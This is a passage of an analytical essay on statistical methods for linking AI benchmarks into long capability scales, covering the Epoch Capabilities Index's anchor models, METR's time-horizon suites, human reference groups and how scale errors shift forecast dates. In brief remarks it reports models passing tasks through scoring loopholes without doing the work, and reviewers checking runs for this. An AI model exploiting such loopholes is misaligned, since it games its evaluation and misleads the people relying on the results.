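Few models can get a useful score on both a 2019 benchmark and a 2026 one, so a long scale has to be built from a chain of linked benchmarks. Schools face the same problem when they measure growth from one year to the next. The tutorial *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* describes the usual solution, in which tests for neighbouring grades share items, and these shared items connect the youngest pupils' scale to the oldest's.

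Independent errors in the shift grow with the square root of the number of links. Four links at ±0.33 each give a total error of ±0.65. Errors with a common cause grow faster, because they don't cancel. If leaked answers raise the shift by 0.2 at each link, the total error after four links is 0.8.

Errors in the unit multiply from link to link. If each of four links makes A 10% too large, a distance at the top of the chain comes out 1.1⁴ times its true length, or 46% too long. A steady trend in true ability would then appear to speed up with each new test. A joint fit has the same problem, and it makes the chain harder to see because the software reports one number per model without showing which links that number depends on.

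### Strengthening a weak link

Evaluators should run older models on the new test. Developers usually test only their latest models on a new benchmark, and these are often too close to the old test's ceiling to be the best link models. If the current best model passes 95% of the old items and half the new ones, its results fix the shift to ±0.50. An older model that passes 81% of the old items and 19% of the new ones fixes it to ±0.36, which is nearly as much information as two models like the newer one would provide. Much older models don't help, because they fail nearly all the new items. The evaluator should also repeat the old test with the tools and token budget used for the new one. Epoch AI names evaluation on comparable terms as a priority for improving the stitching method. Developers will withdraw some older models, so it is worth running them on candidate items while they are still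 available.

The new test can include some of the hardest valid items from the old test. Every model that takes the new test then becomes a link model, even if it never took the old one. Thirty items that a model passes 80% of the time carry as much information about its ability as 100 that it passes 95% of the time. The evaluator has to keep the shared items private, since a leak would directly affect the link. The evaluator also has to replace them as models approach 100% on them.

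A benchmark halfway in difficulty between two distant tests can link them, with weaker models supporting the lower link and stronger ones the upper link. With equal numbers of models, this chain gives a smaller error than a direct link once the gap exceeds about 6.6 units. For tests 8 units apart, three ideal link models for each half give a total error of ±0.36, while using all six to link the tests directly gives ±0.43. For tests 4 units apart, the chain gives ±0.26 and the direct link ±0.18. An intermediate benchmark can help at smaller gaps if it brings in models that could not have linked the two tests directly.

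**It helps to run each model repeatedly on each item and record its pass rate.** *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which pass rates were enough to calibrate items reliably with as few as two test-takers, between 30 and 60 times fewer than pass-or-fail results needed. But the simulated pass rates had an error of only one percentage point, which takes about 2,500 runs for an item passed half the time. That is feasible for short questions but not for tasks that cost hundreds of dollars per attempt. The simulations also gave abilities and difficulties the same average, so most test-takers' results were informative about most items. Extra runs can't remove a peculiarity that two link models share, so if the budget allows either another hundred runs of one model or a first run of another developer's model, the new model is usually the better choice.

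## Fixing the zero point and the unit at the top of the scale

Adding a harder benchmark to a scale usually changes many of the old numbers slightly, because new results revise some of the estimates. The scale's maintainer decides which numbers keep their published values by choosing an anchor. This choice determines which published numbers the errors affect, but it doesn't make any estimate more accurate.

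### Four kinds of anchor

| Anchor | What stays constant when a harder benchmark is added | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two reference models | the values of those two models | potentially every other value, with the largest changes usually far from the pair |
| An average over items or models | the average | every model and item, even if the new results conflict with nothing |
| Fixed values for old items | the difficulties and slopes of those items | models with new results, and any item whose value is not fixed |
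| Human working time | the meaning of an hour | models that took the new tasks, and others if all models share one curve |

Setting the zero point and unit by averages is simple, but it can make published numbers drift as benchmarks are added. Epoch AI uses averages for its raw scale, where difficulties average zero and slopes have a geometric mean of 1. Suppose 41 benchmarks satisfy these rules and someone adds another whose difficulty is 4.2 units above the average. The average rises by 0.1, so every ability and difficulty must fall by 0.1 to return the average to zero. If the new benchmark has a slope of 2, every distance on the scale also grows by 1.7%. Neither change reflects anything learned about the older models. Both changes cancel out on the published index because Epoch AI converts the raw values using two reference models.

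If the zero point is the average ability of all models, it rises as stronger models are added. For example, if 100 models average 0 and ten models with abilities of 3 are added, the average rises by 0.27, and every older model's ability estimate falls by 0.27 although its performance has not changed.

Fixing old items avoids this drift, but the unit then depends on items that may give little information about current models. Ho and colleagues anchored their scale to WinoGrande, and they expect that o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything on it right. Its slope therefore comes from the scores of much weaker models. If that slope is 10% off relative to the other benchmarks' slopes, every distance at the top of the scale is also about 10% off.

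A stable ranking does not guarantee a stable unit. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used an ability scale to estimate how fast the price of AI services falls after adjusting for model quality. Zhu's main estimate was 0.73 log points a year, which roughly halves prices each year. Zhu then left out benchmarks flagged for contamination (models may have seen the answers in training). The old and new rankings agreed almost perfectly, at 0.998, but the price trend changed by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original estimate. Forecasters face the same risk because they also use the distances between models, not just their order.

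### The ECI's two reference models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If θ is a model's raw ability, its index value is

ECI = 130 + 20 × (θ − θ_Claude) / (θ_GPT-5 − θ_Claude)

Epoch AI applies this conversion separately to each set of plausible abilities from its Bayesian fit. The two reference models therefore always score exactly 130 and 150, with no uncertainty. Every other model's interval expresses uncertainty about its position relative to those two.

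For example, a table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-5 at 150.00 with no interval and Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.93 with an interval from 146.6 to 152.6. GPT-5 has no interval because any error in its raw ability appears in the intervals of the other models, not because Epoch AI measured it more precisely than Opus 4.5.

The error grows with distance from the anchors. Suppose the best estimate of the raw gap between the anchors is 2.0, but 1.8 and 2.2 are also plausible. The table converts four raw abilities, all measured relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using each of the three gaps.

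| Raw ability above Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ECI if the gap is 1.8 | ECI if the gap is 2.0 | ECI if the gap is 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 141 | 140 | 139 |
| 2.0 | 152 | 150 | 148 |
| 4.0 | 174 | 170 | 166 |
| 5.0 | 186 | 180 | 175 |

A 10% error in the gap between the anchors moves a model halfway between them by about 1 point and a model at 170 by about 4, even if the model's raw ability is known exactly. The frontier is already above 170. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, which is 44 points above the lower anchor and 24 above the upper one. An error of up to 10% in the gap could put its score anywhere from 170 to 179.

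All strong models share this error, so their separate intervals overstate the uncertainty about which model is ahead. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Stretching the scale by 10% would widen that lead from 2 points to 2.2, and no amount of stretching could reverse it.

The ratio between two rates of progress also doesn't depend on the anchors. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If the true gap between the anchors were 10% smaller, the rates would be 15.6 and 6.7, and their ratio would still be 2.3. But a forecast that the frontier will reach 200 by a certain date depends on the anchors, unless the forecaster recalculates the target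 along with the trend.

An anchor also needs an exact definition. The name Claude 3.5 Sonnet covers two releases, which scored 1.81 (June 2024) and 1.97 (October 2024) on the scale of Ho and colleagues. GPT-5 scored 2.65, so the gap between the anchors is 0.84 with the June release and 0.68 with the October one. The frontier's gain of 0.55 units a year would convert to 13 ECI points a year with the June release and 16 with the October one.

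The anchor model's reasoning setting also matters, because a model can score higher when it is allowed more reasoning. Aigazine reports that Epoch AI found a bug that had mislabelled GPT-5's reasoning level. The high and medium settings had the same ECI of about 150, so the mistake had little effect. If they had differed by 2 points, using the wrong one as the anchor would have changed Fable 5.2's value by about 4 points.

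Two indices that use the same formula are not necessarily comparable. According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic calculates an internal version from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect the internal version to Epoch AI's public data, so its values can't be read as values on the public index. Anthropic looks for acceleration by dividing the recent slope of the trend by the earlier slope, and that ratio doesn't depend on the zero point or the unit.

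### Moving the anchors to newer models

Epoch AI says it may revisit its calibration points as new models and benchmarks arrive. Newer points would be closer to the frontier, but they would move the uncertainty to older models, and they would help only if they were well measured.

In the same example, GPT-5's raw ability is 2.0 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, Fable 5.2's is 4.4 above it, and a future model's is 6.0 above it, which gives the future model an ECI of 190. The maintainer could keep the present anchors or fix GPT-5 at 150 and Fable 5.2 at 174. In each row below, only one raw ability is uncertain.

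| Anchors | Ability in doubt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Future model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | GPT-5, by ±0.2 | 130 | 185 to 197 |
| GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 | GPT-5, by ±0.2 | 126 to 133 | 189 to 191 |
| GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2, by ±0.5 | 125 to 133 | 183 to 201 |

The new anchors almost remove the uncertainty about the future model if Fable 5.2 is well measured, but they increase it if Fable 5.2 is poorly measured. The newest model is usually near the ceiling of most benchmarks, so it would be better to wait until it has scored in the middle range of several harder ones before setting the anchors.

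The maintainer could also keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet and replace only the upper anchor. An error of 0.2 in a gap of 4.4 is less than 5%, so the future model would score between 187 and 193. Old comparisons would keep their lower reference point, although GPT-5 would no longer score exactly 150. This seems the best compromise for an index meant to cover many years. However, the chain of links between the two anchors would grow longer over time, which would increase the linking error.

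Changing the anchors without refitting the data is harmless if the maintainer publishes the conversion, because readers can then convert between old and new values. Comparisons with older models become unreliable when a forecaster plots values from before and after the change on one chart without converting them.

### Human working time

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in human working time, a unit that exists outside the test. Nguyen and Fithian call this approach capability anchoring and describe it in three steps. The analyst estimates task difficulties and AI abilities from the results, estimates how difficulty rises with human working time, and then finds the working time whose difficulty matches each model's ability. The Lexile Framework, an earlier example, ties reading ability to an outside measure in the same way.

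The second step depends on a function f that converts human time to difficulty. In the simpler of Nguyen and Fithian's two statistical models,

log-odds of a pass = β(θ − f(log₂ t))

where t is the task's human time, θ is the AI model's ability and all AI models share the slope β. METR's standard analysis assumes that f is a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian let it be a smooth curve that can bend but never fall. They fix its two ends so that difficulty equals log₂ t for the shortest and the longest task, which sets the zero point and the unit of the difficulty scale.

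Adding a longer task moves the upper end and stretches the difficulty scale. The stretching alone doesn't change the time horizons, because using the curve to convert difficulty back to hours undoes it. The time horizons can change if the new results change the curve's shape, if other tasks enter the suite, or if METR corrects a human completion time.

Because the fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, a small error in ability there becomes a large error in the horizon. Suppose each doubling of human time normally adds 1 unit of difficulty, but the stretch from 2 to 30 minutes adds only 0.5 in total. An error of 0.25 units then covers half the stretch, which changes the horizon by a factor of almost 4. Elsewhere, the same error would change the horizon by 19%.

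Nguyen and Fithian compared their two models with a baseline by dividing METR's 79 task families into five groups, fitting each model to four of them and predicting the results on the fifth. The baseline was the logistic curve with one shared slope, the version that had predicted best in METR's own tests. They used four measures of error, two for the predicted chances of success in general and two for the horizons near 50% and 80%, and weighted the tasks in three ways. Both models had a lower average error than the baseline in all twelve comparisons. The second, more elaborate model gives each task its own difficulty, allows similar tasks to be unusually hard or easy together, and accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree.

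Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The study is therefore good evidence that the middle of the old trend is misleading. It hardly changes the horizons of the strongest models, for which the three fitted curves nearly coincided.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also raises doubts about whether METR's published figures measure time. They took the abilities from their second model and skipped the step that converts them back through f. With only a zero point and a unit chosen, those abilities reproduced METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the second model's own horizons did. In practice, METR's scale behaves like an ordinary ability scale labeled in minutes, and the labels are accurate where f is close to a straight line.

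Nothing guarantees that the line stays straight beyond the suite's longest tasks, at about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian argue that f could become unusually flat or steep there. Take a model whose ability is 2 units above the difficulty of a 30-hour task:

| Difficulty added by each doubling beyond 30 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 480 hours |
| 1 unit | 120 hours |
| 2 units | 60 hours |

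The same ability gives horizons that differ by a factor of eight. A straight-line fit can't reveal such a bend because its slope is constant. Plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time can reveal it, but only if some models pass the longer tasks and others fail them.

Human time is also a poor anchor where it doesn't predict whether AI models succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR, which found a low correlation between human time and model success on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues, who found a similar result for a wide range of paid work. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that some other property of the tasks may work better for robotics.

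### Human reference groups

People can also take the tests and be placed on the same scale as the models. A maintainer could then set average adults at 0 and experts in the field at 100, which would be easier for most readers to interpret than scores such as 130 and 150.

A 2026 version of the ECI uses nine human groups, ranging from average people to committees of domain experts, as reference points. Its single-scale version keeps the usual two models as anchors. The single scale worked badly for people. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but near chance on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single number can therefore put both groups in the right order on both tests. The single-scale version leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy, so the human groups' positions on it partly reflect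 that choice.

The main analysis instead estimates four abilities for each model and human group, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and legacy question answering. By late August 2026, the best models had probably surpassed every human group on scientific knowledge. They were about level with skilled generalists on long tasks and still behind the experts on fluid intelligence. People were ahead on the older question-answering tests, but nobody had run the newest models on them. "Human level" is therefore at a different point on each scale.

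The positions of the human groups are also uncertain. The data filled only 6% of the grid, and the fit gave a consistent set of skills only after its creators added assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups much lower on long tasks, by an average of 2.7 units. In those four runs, the best models were about to overtake every group, while in the other six they would not pass the expert committees until mid-2027. Using these groups to set the scale would have carried that disagreement into every AI model's position.

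Human groups' scores also reach floors and ceilings. Skilled generalists score 22% on the hardest GPQA questions, which is no better than guessing, so the result gives only an upper limit on their ability. On a benchmark hard enough to separate the strongest AI models, even experts may fail every item, in which case their results cannot be used to measure how far above them a model is.

Committees of experts extend the range a little. Estimated working time extends it further, but if no person or team has completed a task, its human time is a guess. Outperforming experts on one kind of test also doesn't show that a model exceeds people generally. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

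Above the best humans, an anchor has to be a set of items or an AI model. A model with openly published weights is practical because evaluators can keep a copy and run it on each new benchmark, even long after its developer has moved on to newer models. A saved copy also can't learn answers that leak later. But Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models tune them more heavily to benchmarks, so the maintainer should check a candidate on private tests first. Such an anchor keeps the numbers comparable but doesn't give them any human meaning, which a report can supply by listing specific things that models at each level have done.

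### Rules for new versions

Epoch AI points out that a joint fit can shift a model's published value even when the anchors are fixed and the model's own scores haven't changed. o3 has an ECI of 146.8 in one Epoch AI table and 147.1 in another, although GPT-5 is at 150 in both. A 0.3-point change hardly matters, but a larger one could be mistaken for progress.

People also forecast in these units. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is a prediction market with answers in 5-point ranges, such as 170 to 175. If Epoch AI changes its method, the market uses the latest official values. But if the meaning of the scores changes, the person who settles the market may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. A 10% change in the estimated gap between the anchors could move Fable 5.2 from 174 to 179, into the next range.

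A few rules would prevent most of the confusion:

1. **Keep the old scale.** Save the data, code and values of each version under a number, and go on calculating the old version for a while. The commercial index from Artificial Analysis has version numbers. EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026) reports that version 5 added two benchmarks and upgraded three others.
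2. **Define the anchors exactly.** Give the release, the reasoning setting and the tools of each reference model, or the version of each reference item.
3. **Publish the conversion.** Using the models that appear in both versions, find the straight line that best converts old values to new ones, and give its two constants with their uncertainty.
4. **State which numbers moved, and why.** If an old value of 166 converts to 168 but the new version shows 171, the remaining 3 points come from new evidence or a new method. List the models with the largest such changes.
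5. **Change one thing at a time.** Run the new method on the old data before adding new benchmarks. Epoch AI published its switch to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, an author page, and its newsletter announced Fable 5.2's record a week later. Anyone comparing that record with a value from October needs to know how much the switch alone changed.
6. **Recalculate the whole trend in one version.** If some models can't be refitted, convert their old values and mark them on the chart, with the conversion error added to their intervals.

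## Checking an extended scale, with METR's longer task suites as the case

A statistical fit will place the newest models somewhere on an extended scale even if the extension failed. To check the extension, an analyst needs results that could contradict the fit, such as abilities already known from other data, or passes and failures left out of the fit. METR lengthened its task suite twice in 2026, in January and in November, and its figures from the January change illustrate such checks on real data.

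### Four checks and how each can fail

An analyst can check the method by removing the hardest old items, so that some models pass nearly everything left, as the newest models do on the full test. The ability intervals estimated from the remaining items should still contain the estimates from the full data. The analyst then treats the removed items as a new test and links them to the remaining items using a few models' results on both sets. This should reproduce the original ability estimates.

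Suppose an old test has 80 items at a difficulty of 0 and 20 at a difficulty of 3, all with a slope of 1, and a model has an ability of 3. The standard error of its ability estimate is 0.34 with all 100 items and 0.53 with the 20 hard ones hidden. Because the two estimates share most of their data, they would typically differ by about 0.4, so a difference of that size for one model is no cause for concern. If hiding the hard items raised the estimates of ten models by 0.4 each, the method would be biased, because independent errors would average out to about 0.13. This check tests only the method, since the hidden items come from the old test and can't show whether the new items measure the same skills.

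Leaving out one link model or benchmark at a time shows whether the link depends on any single one of them. Suppose the gap between two tests is estimated from three link models as 4.8, 5.1 and 6.0 units. The average is 5.3, and leaving out each model in turn gives 5.55, 5.40 and 4.95. The spread of the three estimates implies an error of ±0.36 in the average, close to the ±0.33 that the standard-error formula gave for three link models passing 95% of the old items and 10% of the new ones. If the third estimate were 7.0, the error would be ±0.69, about twice what the formula predicts, and the analyst should look for a cause such as leaked answers.

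Models in the middle range of both tests should also get the same ability from each. The analyst should keep a few of these models out of the linking calculation, because a line fitted through three link models will pass close to all three even when it is wrong. The pattern of disagreement helps to identify the cause:

| Difference between new and old ability | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| the same for every model | the zero point is wrong |
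| grows steadily with ability | the unit is wrong |
| confined to one developer's models | the tests measure different skills, or answers leaked |
| no pattern, but larger than the standard errors | testing conditions differed, or the standard errors are too small |

The most demanding check is to predict pass rates on tasks that were not used in the fit. Claude Opus 4.6's published curve, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, predicts a 40% pass rate on 24-hour tasks. METR got a steeper curve after removing the model's failures on short tasks, and that curve has a horizon of 9 hours and predicts 29%. On 20 new 24-hour tasks, the expected scores would be 8 and 6, and each would typically vary by about 2 by chance. Distinguishing the two curves would require more than 80 independent 24-hour tasks.

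The unseen tasks should come from whole task families that the analyst left out of the fit. If the analyst left out only single runs, other runs of the same task would usually be enough to predict their results. The analyst should also score predictions for the longest tasks separately, because a fit can be accurate on average but wrong for those tasks.

### What changed in Time Horizon 1.1

METR released the first extension, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53. The resulting suite has 228 tasks, 102 of them unchanged from the original. All the new tasks came from HCAST, a METR collection that the original suite had used only in part. Most of the tasks that METR removed or revised had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

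METR's original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on six of them. The new suite has 31 such tasks, but METR had timed people on only five, so the whole increase consists of tasks with estimated times. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of estimated times across the new suite at 29%, or about 66 tasks. That means 84% of the long tasks have estimated times, compared with only about a fifth of the others.

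The makers of most linked tests calculate a conversion between them. METR instead assumes that an hour of human work means the same in both of its suites, and plots old and new values on one axis. The best test of this assumption is to measure the same models on both suites. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available or were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR kept the old values for those three and fitted one trend line through old and new values.

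The announcement lists both values for seven models. The last two columns give the upper limit of the 95% interval divided by the lower limit.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change | Interval ratio, old | Interval ratio, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 3.4 | 2.7 |
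| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 4.1 | 4.3 |

The extra long tasks greatly narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. The other intervals changed little, as one would expect for models that already failed plenty of tasks.

Six of the seven new values lie inside the old intervals, and the November version of GPT-4 falls just below its old lower limit of 4.0 minutes. This is weaker support than it seems, because the old intervals allow for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks. If every task counted equally and the revised tasks behaved like the originals, the change of suite would typically move an estimate by about 0.6 of its old standard error. GPT-5's estimate moved about twice that far,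 and the November GPT-4's moved about four times as far.

### A stretched unit that depends on two models

On the new suite, the strong models rose and the weak ones fell, which is the pattern a wrong unit would produce. Measured in doublings of human time, the seven models are 27% further apart on the new suite than on the old one. This increase depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4. It stays between 19% and 34% when any one model is left out, but drops to 6% when both GPT-4 versions are.

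Removing one version of GPT-4 at a time understates the influence of each, because the other remains. An analyst should therefore also leave out models by family or by developer. Among the five recent models, which have horizons of an hour or more, there is little sign that an hour means something different in the two suites. The suites disagree only at horizons of a few minutes, where human time is a poor guide to difficulty. The November GPT-4's horizon was 57% longer than the March version's on the old suite, but the two differed by 3% on the new suite.

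METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. As a result, the trend since 2023 looks steeper on the new suite, partly because the GPT-4 values fell. A forecaster who kept the old GPT-4 values and added new values for recent models would mix the two trends.

### Separating new tasks from new software

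METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. Changing the tasks and the software together would normally make it impossible to tell which one moved a horizon. But METR ran three models in all four combinations, with these results in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
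|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Moving from the old tasks to the new suite raises o3's time horizon by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowers it by 17% on the old tasks but barely changes it on the new suite, so no single correction for the software would work on both. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria on the old tasks, and suspects that Vivaria's prompts and tools happened to suit those models.

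METR ran two more models under both programs, using only the old tasks. The time horizon of Opus 4.5 fell by 7%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 34%, from 122 to 164 minutes, although Sonnet's scores did not differ significantly. A change of a third can arise on identical tasks, so o3's 29% rise between the two suites is unremarkable. The difference in software can't explain the fall in the March GPT-4's time horizon, because METR ran that model on the new tasks in Vivaria.

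Longer tasks add another way for testing conditions to distort a result, because a model that runs out of tokens halfway through a two-day job fails whatever its ability. Before calculating a horizon, METR checks whether the model had a large enough token budget, and software and human reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting a loophole. A developer linking two suites should apply the same checks to the old runs, or improvements in testing will look like improvements in the models.

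### How long the extra room lasted

On 20 February, about three weeks after the release, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval reached 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, describes the expanded suite as already nearly saturated. The additional long tasks had provided little room for measuring the successor to Opus 4.5.

The January extension was also a rough trial of the hiding check, because METR had first measured Opus 4.5 on the old suite, which had fewer than half as many long tasks. The old central estimate was close to the new one, but this is only one model, and the added long tasks have the same kind of estimated times as most of the old ones. METR publishes its run data, so anyone can do a fuller check by removing the 31 long tasks, refitting the curves and comparing the horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 with their published values.

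### Predicting results on unseen tasks

When Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on unseen task families, two of their error measures scored the horizon directly. The measure for the 50% horizon penalizes a failure on a task shorter than the horizon as much as a pass on a longer one. The measure for the 80% horizon penalizes the failure four times as much as the pass, because a model should rarely fail tasks shorter than its 80% horizon.

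The two models' better scores are good evidence about the suite as a whole but weak evidence about the top of the scale, because 86% of the tasks take people less than eight hours, and these tasks dominate the averages.

A scale that forecasters will use must predict left-out results within the suite, but passing this check also doesn't show which growth curve to extend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 data with a Bayesian item response model, compares four possible growth curves for the time horizon. All four predicted left-out results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

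Nguyen and Fithian propose a diagnostic chart that needs no new runs. It plots each model's predicted chance of success at fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the model's release date. Where human time predicts difficulty well, the lines for different lengths stay apart. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes nearly coincide, as expected from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. For a longer suite, an analyst would add lines for 32 and 64 hours. If those two lines nearly coincided, a model could double its horizon from 32 to 64 hours with hardly any gain in ability.

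### How errors in human times move the horizons

An error shared by the human times in both suites would not show up in any of these comparisons. METR usually has about four people attempt a task and treats the geometric mean of the successful times as exact. ErnestScribbler refitted the horizons in November 2026 without that assumption, allowing for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the tasks nobody completed.

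Random errors widen the intervals by only 14%, because they partly cancel across many separate tasks. Systematic errors don't cancel. If they were off by a factor of 2.3, the usual difference between people, the true value of a published 5-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 2 to 11.5 hours.

Counting the failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, by ErnestScribbler's figures. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours, and a third gives up after 8. METR would use the geometric mean of the two successes, 2.8 hours. If the third person would have needed at least 8 hours, the geometric mean of all three is at least 4 hours, or 41% more. In its January note on the limitations of the time horizon, METR agrees that counting failures would increase the estimated task lengths, but says it left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The right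 correction is therefore probably between zero and ErnestScribbler's figures. Using the arithmetic mean of successful times instead of the geometric mean would also raise the average, by about 25%.

Some errors have the opposite effect. The people METR timed had less background knowledge of each task than someone doing the same work in their own job, so their times are probably too long for an experienced employee. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) corrected for random error, which lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12.0 hours to 7.6. Raising that figure by 28–47% to account for failed attempts would bring it back up to roughly 10 or 11 hours. Combining the corrections this way is crude because both change the same human times, but it shows why a reader shouldn't apply just one.

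The growth rate is much more reliable than the horizons, because multiplying all task times by the same factor changes every model's horizon by the same proportion. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. A bias that grows with task length could be an exception. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. If the people timed on day-long tasks work twice as fast as those timed on ten-minute tasks, the scale would be one doubling too short between those lengths. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data on who attempted which task, and has asked METR for it.

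METR could test the estimated times by having people do a sample of the long tasks. Its figures for how much estimates and timings vary suggest that four successful attempts at each of 16 tasks would determine the average ratio of measured to estimated time to within about a third. That would be enough to detect a twofold bias, but it would take more than 500 hours of skilled work even if every task took only eight hours.

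### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is about three-quarters of a doubling above 16 hours, where the old suite became unreliable. With the longer tasks, the estimate no longer has to depend on a few tasks at the top of the range.

The human times matter even more here than in January. If the times for the new tasks were systematically wrong by the factor of 2.3, the 27 hours would correspond to anything from 12 to 62 hours. Direct comparisons with people avoid part of this problem because they don't require a curve to convert task length into difficulty. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

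The old suite gives no reliable upper limit for the models with the longest horizons, so they can't be used to check that the new suite's scale matches the old one. Models such as o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are better suited, with horizons of about two to five hours on Time Horizon 1.1. If their horizons on the new tasks are similar, an hour means the same on both suites up to about five hours. This would be little evidence about tasks that take several days, because these models would fail nearly all of them.

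The hiding check is more useful for the top of the range. An analyst can remove all tasks longer than 16 hours from the new results, refit the curves and see whether the intervals still contain the 27 hours. If the shorter tasks alone gave a range of 40 to 90 hours, either the assumed curve would be wrong or the longer tasks would be harder than their human times imply. Predictions beyond the new suite can't be tested until someone builds longer tasks and models attempt them.

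The update also includes open-ended tasks that require judgement, which are much harder to place on the same scale. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Scored as pass or fail, the task gives only an upper limit on ability, because every model fails it. The researchers' grades are more informative, since they rose from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. To link such grades to a scale of human working time, METR would need people to do the same tasks and graders to mark both sets of work without knowing which was which. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

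## How far a trend can be projected past the hardest tasks

Extending the trend line on a chart of time horizons gives a projected date for AI to complete month-long tasks. That date depends on three assumptions: that the chart places the newest models correctly, that progress will continue at the same pace, and that a month-long horizon will be meaningful, although no suite contains enough month-long tasks to define it.

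Different evidence bears on each assumption. Adding hard tasks improves the estimates for today's models but does little to predict how fast horizons will grow over the next year. A long record of past models helps establish the growth rate, even if every horizon in it is off by the same factor. The meaning of a 1,000-hour horizon depends on what 1,000-hour tasks are like, and neither kind of evidence settles that.

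### Turning scale errors into dates

If horizons double every T months, an error in a horizon shifts a forecast date by

shift in months = T × log₂(error factor)

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months across METR's old and new suites. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. The date on which AI reaches a given horizon could therefore be 4.3 months earlier or later. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress. If horizons doubled every seven months instead, the shift would be 8 months and the interval would cover 25.

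The table starts from the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Months, doubling every 3.6 months | Months, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1.9 | 7 | 13 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.6 | 9 | 18 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 6.2 | 22 | 43 |

An error in the human times shifts every date in a column by the same number of months, while an error in the doubling time shifts the dates of distant targets more. If the 3.6-month doubling time is off by 10%, the date for 100 hours moves by less than a month and the date for 2,000 hours by more than two months. That 10% error would shift a date by 4.3 months, as much as the error in the human times does, only if the target were twelve doublings away.

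The 4.3 months apply to a forecast of when AI can do 100 hours of real work. But an error shared by all the human times cancels out in a forecast of when METR will publish a figure of 100 hours.

### Why the newest models should count for less

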